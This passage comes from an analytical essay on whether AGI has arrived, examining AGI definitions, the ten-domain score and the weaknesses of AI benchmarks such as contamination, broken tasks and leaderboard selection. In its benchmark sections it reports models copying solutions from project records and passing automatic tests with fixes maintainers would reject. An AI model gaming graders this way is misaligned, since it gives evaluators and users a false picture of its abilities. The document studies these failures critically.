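OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The response treats such definitions as a recent attempt to replace a cognitive idea with an economic one, but the charter predates Chollet's paper, and Gubrud mentioned industrial operations in 1997.

The charter's definition also does not seem weaker. It requires machines to outperform people, while the essay requires only that they match them. It also requires autonomy, a condition the response supports and the essay rejects. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues instead object that economic value is a contentious goal for research, and that a definition based on it reduces scientific and social questions to an economic measure.

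The response's suspicion of commercial motives is better supported for another definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject this definition because narrow technologies can also make a lot of money. The iPhone, for example, has earned billions, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

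The response can consistently reject economic definitions of AGI, though, and still cite AI's modest effect on the economy as a sign that something is missing, as it does in its fifth premise. Economic effects can be evidence about AGI without being part of its definition.

### The ten-domain score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". The paper has more than thirty authors, including Marcus. To make the definition measurable, they start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of mental-test data. They leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch, divide the rest into ten domains worth 10% each, and count a total score of 100% as AGI.

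| Domain | An example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
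| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone you met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

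On-the-spot reasoning, the domain closest to what the response means by flexibility, covers new problems that learned habits alone can't solve. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 in this domain and GPT-5 scored 7, so the results do not suggest that the models can only repeat familiar patterns. GPT-5 did miss the point for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Both models' scores of zero for storing new long-term memories support the response more strongly. A system that learns nothing from one conversation to the next falls well short of the open-ended learning that Voss wanted.

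Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the ways developers cover up such gaps. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier work, and a model that makes up facts can use a search engine. These substitutes are useful, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they create a brittle impression of generality, and that rereading does not scale to tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated context.

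Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could have a total score of 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten results. They also admit that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that scorers still decide how to choose weights, adapt human tests and treat memory. It adds that the definition leaves unclear whether a machine may wait for prompts, one of the main points on which the essay and the response disagree.

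This definition, too, is a battery of tests. Legg and Hutter had criticised an earlier proposal to measure machines with psychological tests, because a machine built for those tests might get a respectable IQ score and be "next to useless" at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by specifying tasks instead of fixed sets of questions. They usually treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on them. The response is right that they care about generalisation beyond familiar benchmarks, but they test for it with broader and better tests and, like the essay, judge a machine by what it gets right. The more important difference is that the essay lists impressive things models have done, whereas a battery drawn from a map of human abilities also includes the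 easy things they fail at.

No official score seems to exist for any newer model. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, used the scores from the original study. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025 and does not measure GPT-6 Astra or its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that anyone may apply the tests and publish an estimate. Different graders could reach different totals, however.

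### Whether the meaning was stable

The opening of the same paper contradicts the response's account of the term's history. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, call AGI "frustratingly nebulous" and "a constantly moving goalpost", and write that the criteria shift as machines master tasks that people once thought required human intellect. Four months later, Marcus co-signed the statement that the meaning had stayed broadly stable for many years. The experts' own texts do not support reconciling the two accounts by saying that experts kept to one meaning while everyone else changed theirs.

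Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, including Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the essay, call the belief that AGI has a shared meaning an "illusion of consensus". They count at least eight senses of the word "general" in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system performs, its ability to learn any task through training, and its performance on data that was not in its training set. A system can be general in one sense and narrow in another. In 2007, Legg and Hutter expected that "our concept of intelligence will continue to evolve" along with technology.

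The meaning has shifted towards stricter standards as well as weaker ones. The AGI pioneers saw the human level as an arbitrary point that machines would one day pass. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

The first premise still holds in a narrower form. Voss, Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Marcus define intelligence quite differently, but all require competence beyond familiar tasks. The response depends on little more than that, because Chen and colleagues also accept flexible, general competence as the standard. It is harder to show that reliability and self-chosen goals were settled parts of the original meaning, so anyone who argues that current systems are not AGI because they lack them has to explain why they are necessary.

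### Announcements that AGI has arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, announced AGI in a 2023 essay, before Chen and colleagues did. Musser reports that their reason was that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. This argument is based on flexibility, so it does not fit the response's claim that people announce AGI by replacing flexibility with benchmark scores.

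Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so he can call the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He believes predicting text is a special task because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that a machine that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of requests. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. He thinks language is not so cleanly separated from other abilities in language models.

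This argument's weak point is that it sets no minimum level of ability. If a barely articulate machine can have AGI, the term no longer implies anything like human competence, which is why the essay also requires depth. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, raises Chollet's objection that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn much better than today's models from far less text.

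OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear how well the model could do advanced work in the real world without critical errors. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) compared the announcement with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which would require evidence that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work.

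Brockman did not rely on that definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes another report in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler says more bluntly that it has become a marketing term. These comments support the response's suspicion of commercial motives much better than anything in the essay does, since Chen and colleagues at least set out criteria that a critic can check.

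Goertzel has also been using Astra. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

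## How a benchmark score can exceed the ability it stands for

The third premise of the response is that benchmark scores are weak evidence of flexible, general and reliable competence. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly to check a test result. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A spelling test read aloud in a noisy room has poor construct validity because the scores depend partly on hearing.

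Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Nearly every one had a weakness. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused questions written for another purpose, which can make their scores misleading. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students sit it without calculators. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

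The review only covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, so it doesn't evaluate the particular results in Chen and colleagues' essay. Poor construct validity can also make a score too low, but the response's argument depends on the more specific claim that scores tend to be too high.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions it has never seen, and has memorised the answers to 30% of a test. It gets the memorised questions right and solves 60% of the other 70%:

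0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

The model scores 72% on the benchmark but 60% on a fresh test of equal difficulty, where it has no memorised answers to use, so its benchmark score is 12 points too high. We can also calculate how much of the benchmark it had memorised. If p is its real ability (0.6) and m is the share of the test it has memorised, the excess is m × (1 − p), so m is 0.12 divided by 0.4, or 30%.

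The excess shrinks as models improve. A model that can solve 90% of unseen questions and has memorised the same 30% of the test scores 93%, only 3 points too high. It leads the weaker model by 21 points on the old test and by 30 on a fresh one.

This calculation assumes that the memorised questions are no harder or easier than the rest. The model still scores 60% if it could have solved all of them anyway, but 90% if it would have failed them all. The fresh test also has to be large enough. With 30 questions, the standard error of a 60% score is about 9 points, so a drop from 72% to 60% could easily be bad luck. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points.

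Tests with new questions have exposed such gaps. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely reason. The response links such problems to money, but the review points out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Once a benchmark is popular, researchers keep whichever methods do well on it, so the methods gradually become fitted to the test.

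The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a real problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it. Hidden tests then check the model's fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and developers widely used it to advertise new models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

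One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds about each task. Each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task in at least some cases. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for, yet the model's written reasoning mentioned the option and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

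This is convincing evidence that models had seen some of the answers. We can't tell from it how many points they gained, because OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each model had memorised.

The other reason is faulty tasks, which lower scores. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found that at least 59.4% were faulty, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. If OpenAI's count is right, a model that had not memorized what the tests require would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, and further gains this close to the limit may come from such memorization.

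OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. A human-supervised automated check flagged 27.4%, which leaves 72.6% sound. Even if a model solved every sound task, at least 7.7 points of an 80.3% score must have come from broken ones. Engineers who reviewed the tasks judged 34.1% broken, which raises that minimum to 14.4 points. Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little and accept an incomplete fix. But most of the faults make a task harder to pass, so a model that passes anyway has either guessed an unstated requirement or already knew it.

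### Practice on similar questions

Training on material that closely resembles a test can also raise a model's score. The response objects to this practice, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it can help. The paper studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers can partly prepare for the Arena, even though its requests come from the public and keep changing, because some requests recur. Of those made in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month.

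Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model for the same length of time on data containing different amounts of Arena material. They compared each copy with a rival model on 500 difficult Arena requests, using another model as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena material in training | Wins against the rival | MMLU score |
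|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate doubled while the MMLU score stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. This is plausible, but MMLU is a different kind of test, and a model might get better at open-ended requests in general without learning more facts. Testing the model on open-ended requests from another source would have settled the matter better. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

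Developers can raise a score without improving the model by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. The Arena let some companies do this without publishing the other scores. To see how much this helps, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, a gap wide enough for four other developers' models to rank between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

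The 17-point difference between the identical models is well within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way. Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result because every score is partly luck, and the highest probably had good luck. If a developer entered 27 identical models and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed, so the best score would also have partly reflected real quality, but it would still tend to be too high.

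### Right answers from the wrong clues

A model can also do well on questions it has never seen by using clues that the examiners did not intend. The Yale Review describes a neural network that was good at telling malignant skin growths from benign ones, partly because the photographs of malignant growths more often included a ruler.

The response's main evidence on this point is about medicine. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions that combine a short description of a patient with an image, such as an X-ray. The questions came from two sets named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Gu and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the questions. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that, according to clinicians, nobody can answer without the image. With five options, guessing would give 20%. GPT-5's results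 were typical of the better models:

| Change to the questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, all NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, all JAMA questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, 175 questions that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, no image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Options reordered, with image | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, no image | 37.7% | 20.0% |
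| Wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, with image | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped so that a different option is right, 40 questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The 37.7% is the most troubling result, because GPT-5 scored nearly twice what guessing would give on questions it had no proper way to answer. It seems to have drawn its clues from the set of options, much as an experienced quiz player can often spot the answer that the others were built around. Memory is another possible explanation, since many of these questions are online. But a model that simply remembered the diagnosis should still have picked it when the other options were irrelevant, and GPT-5 did no better than chance in that test.

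GPT-4o, by contrast, scored only 3.4% on the same questions without images, mostly because it refused to answer. A doctor would want an assistant to refuse if it had not received the scan, but on a leaderboard that score looks like the worst result.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe these findings as models staying accurate without key inputs and becoming unstable under minor distribution shifts. The description of accuracy without key inputs fits the JAMA questions well, but it fits the 175 questions that need an image less well, because GPT-5 lost over 40% of its correct answers on those.

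The second half is weaker. Reordering the answer options is a minor change, and it did not lower scores when the image was present. Without the image, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right. That could be chance in a single model, but every model tested did worse. Swapping the image lowered scores more, but this is hardly a minor change, since it changes the correct answer. GPT-5 still found the new answer about half the time, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. They also found that newer models did better than older ones even under the stricter conditions, and they accept this as a real but modest gain in ability.

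### Fixes that pass the tests

A model can also satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' own records. Even without copying, a model can pass the tests with a solution that nobody would use.

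In open-source software, a maintainer decides whether to accept, or merge, a proposed change, called a pull request (PR). For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written PRs. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

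Maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as full marks, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower than under automatic grading, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or failed to fix the original problem.

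The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. METR also says the gap does not necessarily reflect a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style. The study is strong evidence against reading a score of 60% as "this model can handle 60% of the work", but weaker evidence that the models lack flexibility, because many capable new employees would also need a round of comments.

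### Medical cases and the people who have them

The gap is wider in a medical experiment in which contamination played no obvious part. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in Britain. Andrew Bean also led the review of benchmarks. Three doctors wrote ten new scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Because the scenarios were new, no model could have seen them in training.

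When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Members of the public then worked through the scenarios with the help of one of the same models. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. They chose the right action just as often as the people using models, and named relevant conditions significantly more often.

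In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66–73% of the time, much less often than when tested alone, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message was incomplete. People also often failed to pick the correct suggestion. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which about a third were correct, and people's final lists were hardly more accurate.

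The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. This is a failure of robustness in the ordinary sense, and a much clearer one than errors caused by reordering the options in an exam.

Exam results did little to predict these outcomes. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often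 than the real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios.

This is partly a shortcoming of the models, even though they could answer correctly when given the facts, because part of a doctor's job is to get the facts from people who don't know which ones matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes this point about medical benchmarks in general, which leave out much of that work by presenting a case that somebody has already put in order. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the conversation with the patient were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Asking a vague, worried person the right question is also a good example of what the response means by flexibility.

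The three models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) provides some evidence on how newer models handle triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. GPT-5.2 was right in 64.1% of cases when the researchers set them out like an exam, and in 68.2% when they wrote them as a patient might. In a separate check, it succeeded in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose one of four letters, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

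So an exam format can hide an ability as well as exaggerate one. But the patient-style messages came from the researchers, so the result does not show how well GPT-5.2 would handle people who forget to mention an important symptom. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also cites work from 2026 in which public chatbots still gave some problematic or unsafe answers to patients' questions.

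### What a flawed score is still worth

Some of this evidence supports the defenders of benchmarks. The models achieved their 94.9% on newly written cases, so they could apply medical knowledge to descriptions they had never seen. Contamination and practice on past questions also have known remedies. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, and a developer cannot train on questions it has never received. The response's claim that benchmarks are "often easily gamed" is much less true of such tests. But keeping questions private doesn't help when a test leaves out the hard part of the job, as the same medical cases also show.

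Another reply is that scores on different tests tend to rise together. If each score mainly reflected preparation for one test, a model's rank on that test would be a poor guide to its rank on another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Models that did well on reasoning tests also tended to do well on knowledge tests, and the rankings matched about as closely across the two kinds of test as within each kind. This is what one would expect if the scores reflected something general.

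We would also expect this if the tests shared a flaw. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), and found that a test's format, such as multiple choice, was a better predictor than its subject of which rankings would agree. Some tests evidently measure something other than what their names suggest. In one question from a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might one that reasons badly. The rankings on this test resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other tests of bias.

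More basically, agreement between rankings can't rule out inflated scores. If contamination added 12 points to every model's score on every test, the rankings would stay the same. The essay claims that models have reached the human level, but rankings can only show that one model is better than another.

An inflated score can still show the range in which a model's real ability lies. If a model scores 72% and has memorised at most 30% of the test, its real ability is between 60% and 72%, under the same assumptions as before. With the same limit on memorising, a score of 44% would mean an ability between 20% and 44%. Memorisation makes the measurement less exact, but the test can still tell these two models apart. METR similarly concludes from its own study that benchmarks are one piece of evidence and should not be decisive.

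Pieces of evidence add up to much less when they share a weakness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flexible system would pass a certain exam 90% of the time and an inflexible but well-prepared one would pass it 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is flexible by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which is weak evidence. Ten passes on independent exams would multiply the odds by about 58, which is strong evidence and the kind of accumulation that Chen and colleagues have in mind. But if the same preparation works for all ten exams, so that a system passes either all of them or none, the ten passes multiply the odds by only 1.5.

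## What correct answers show about the process behind them

The fourth premise of the response is that a machine can match a person's behaviour without having the matching ability. This is true. Two pupils can both write 12 as the answer to 3 × 4, one because she can multiply and the other because he copied her. But in the longer version, Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and conclude that similar behaviour alone "provides no insight" into whether a system has abilities such as judgment, error correction or reliable generalisation. Their own evidence doesn't support this much stronger claim.

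### What "statistical approximation" means

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability close to 1. In the first stage of training, a program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that piece more probable. After enough repetitions, the model approximates the statistics of human writing, which is what the response's title refers to.

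This kind of training sets a goal without determining how the model reaches it. A model can give "95" a high probability after "36 + 59 =" because it has stored that sum or because it has learned a procedure for adding. Both reduce the error, but the stored answer helps only with that sum.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, where the points are pieces of text, the links carry probabilities, and an answer is a path. They infer that a model's conclusion is only where the path stopped, not the result of any evaluation. The description is fair, but it would also fit a pocket calculator, which goes from "36 + 59 =" to "95" with probability 1. The graph leaves out how the system arrives at the probabilities, which is the part in dispute.

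*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the argument that a system can't model some mental capacity because it only predicts the next piece of text, or only does linear algebra. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that the same reasoning would equally justify calling the models mere number crunchers.

The training goal still matters. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) shows that a model trained to predict the next token can fail even on the kind of problem it was trained on, and traces the failure to the training method rather than the network's design. The goal therefore gives us reason to expect certain weaknesses, especially in planning, but we have to test a model to find out whether it has them.

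### A million sums

There are a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, if 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 count separately. Suppose one machine has a table with the answers to 50,000 of them, chosen at random, and can't answer anything else. It will get about 5% of the questions right in a random test, while a machine that has learned to add will get them all right. Other methods fall in between:

| How the machine answers | Share of all sums it gets right |
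|---|---|
| Looks up the answer in the table | 5% |
| Uses the table and knows that order doesn't matter | just under 10% |
| Adds each column but never carries | about 30% |
| Adds each column and carries | 100% |

The machine that never carries is right only when the units and the tens each add up to less than 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to less than 10, so the machine gets 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of the sums right.

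The first machine has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting three random sums right and about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of getting ten right, so ten correct answers almost rule it out, even if nobody looks inside. Mistakes can be even more informative. If a pupil writes that 36 + 59 is 85, the teacher knows that the pupil forgot to carry.

If the examiner takes every question from the table, machines that use the table and machines that add properly all get full marks, so the scores don't show which is which. Contamination has the same effect on a benchmark. The scores also don't distinguish between two methods that always work, such as carrying from right to left and estimating the total before correcting the last digit. And a machine that can add three-digit numbers might still fail with four digits, so that needs to be tested too.

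A system's behaviour on cases it can't have stored is therefore evidence about its process. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have a stronger argument if they said that behaviour on familiar cases reveals little about that process, but this would repeat their complaint about benchmarks.

Their pigeon example is similar. The birds' success with new photographs shows that they hadn't simply memorised each picture, but not whether they had a concept of a person or were using cues such as skin colour and upright shapes. Testing them with silhouettes and shop mannequins might help to settle that. The response is right that the result doesn't show flexible reasoning "beyond the trained context", but finding out whether the birds are capable of it would require testing them in other contexts. Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland, who ran the experiment, seem to have had a higher opinion of the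 birds' ability than the one in the response, since they called their 1964 paper "Complex visual concept in the pigeon".

### The news-rating study

The response's main evidence about language models comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). In the first part of the study, six models classified 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable, using the text of each homepage. The researchers compared the results with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites against set standards. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

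The models correctly identified 85–97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about a third of these. Reliable sites that leaned right were rejected more often than the others.

The researchers then gave some models only a site's web address. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models evidently already knew a good deal about the outlets, and Loru and colleagues reasonably ask whether they were evaluating the pages at all. Relying on prior knowledge is a weakness if a site is new or has changed hands, but people also judge newspapers by reputation. In his *Scientific American* article, Quattrociocchi says people judge a headline partly by what they expect from the outlet's record, then writes that LLMs "cannot carry out these steps".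 Rating a site from its address alone looks very much like using such expectations.

The comparison with ordinary people was much smaller. Fifty Italian-speaking adults with no training in judging sources each looked at six Italian news sites. They first chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. For each site, they browsed the homepage and up to two articles, rated it from 1 to 5 on their chosen criteria, and judged it reliable or not. A system of several agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the same steps but could judge only 27 of the 37 sites because the others blocked its requests.

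According to the longer version, models "often matched human evaluators in their final classifications" while using different criteria. The evaluators they often matched were NewsGuard's experts, with whom the fifty people in this direct comparison showed no meaningful agreement. Gemini and the fifty people largely agreed about which sites were unreliable, but Gemini also rejected 77% of the sites that the people considered reliable. The comparison is therefore only a partial example of different processes producing the same behaviour.

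The criteria did differ, but not in people's favor. Gemini and the human participants both put factual accuracy first. Gemini usually ranked openness about ownership in its top three, as professional fact-checkers might, while people often ranked it last. They cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that people often rely on surface cues and that the model's output looks more like structured verification.

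They nevertheless suggest that people put accuracy first because they reason about content, and that the model does so because of word associations. The rankings can't support this, since both groups ranked accuracy first. The study is fairly careful about such claims, but the response leaves out its cautions. The study's abstract says that models "may rely" on word associations, and the text describes the outputs as a proxy for the process and accepts that the small sample limits how far the results generalise.

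According to the response, people also often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment when the evidence was thin, while models stayed confident. This would be the most relevant finding, because knowing when to hold back is part of good judgment. But the main text of the study contains no measure of confidence, and in the procedure it describes, participants answered yes or no.

The study measured only behaviour, including the verdicts, the rankings and the keywords the models gave as reasons. If behaviour showed nothing about the process behind it, the study couldn't show that people and models judge differently.

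### Epistemia and the seven fault lines

Loru and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Its meaning has since changed somewhat. In *Scientific American*, it refers to a flaw in how people interpret fluent answers. *Epistemological Fault Lines*, published two months after the news study, uses it for an "architectural phenomenon" that persists even when the answers are accurate and the system's confidence is justified.

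The idea is a sensible warning to readers, because a polished answer does tempt people to skip checking it. It is less useful in an argument about AGI, which the response defines as reliable, flexible competence. A condition that remains even when every answer is correct can't show that a system lacks that competence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc present a perspective, not a new experiment. They divide human judgment into seven stages and describe what a language model has in place of each:

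| Fault line | People | Language models, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and a social setting | Start from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions | Cut text into pieces |
| Experience | Remember events and have intuitions about physics and other minds | Have statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have none of their own |
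| Causality | Reason about causes | Follow correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgment | Must always answer |
| Value | Have something at stake | Predict text |

Some of these differences are real. A model hasn't learned how objects fall by dropping them as a child, and it may not recognise "say that again and see what happens" as a threat if it sees only a transcript. But the essay argues that a system can have general intelligence without working as a person does, so these differences refute that argument only if they also affect what the model can do.

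Causality and metacognition (keeping track of what one knows) do affect this, and the paper's claims about them can be tested. It cites studies in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships, which is the right kind of evidence because it comes from new cases. Its claim that models "lack metacognition entirely" and can't refrain from answering goes too far, since GPT-4o mostly refused to answer medical questions when researchers removed the images it needed. The paper's defence is that such a refusal is only wording, with no internal signal of confidence behind it, but one would have to look inside a model to check that.

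### The look-up table and the Martians

After a quick look at the essay, Patrick Lin commented on Daily Nous that its argument seemed to depend on behaviourism. Behaviourism was a programme in psychology for studying the mind without referring to anything inside it, and in philosophy the word also covers the view that being intelligent just means being disposed to behave in certain ways. Salvaggio instead accuses the essay of functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent.

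That description fits behaviourism better. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. The process between the question and the answer therefore matters to them, regardless of whether it happens in neurons or computer chips.

Tim Maudlin's look-up table is an objection to behaviourism. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, mentioned the idea in 1956, and Block worked it out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block starts with the strongest version of behaviourism he can. He defines intelligence as a disposition to give sensible replies to any remarks, "whatever they may be", so that the definition doesn't depend on how clever or gullible a judge is.

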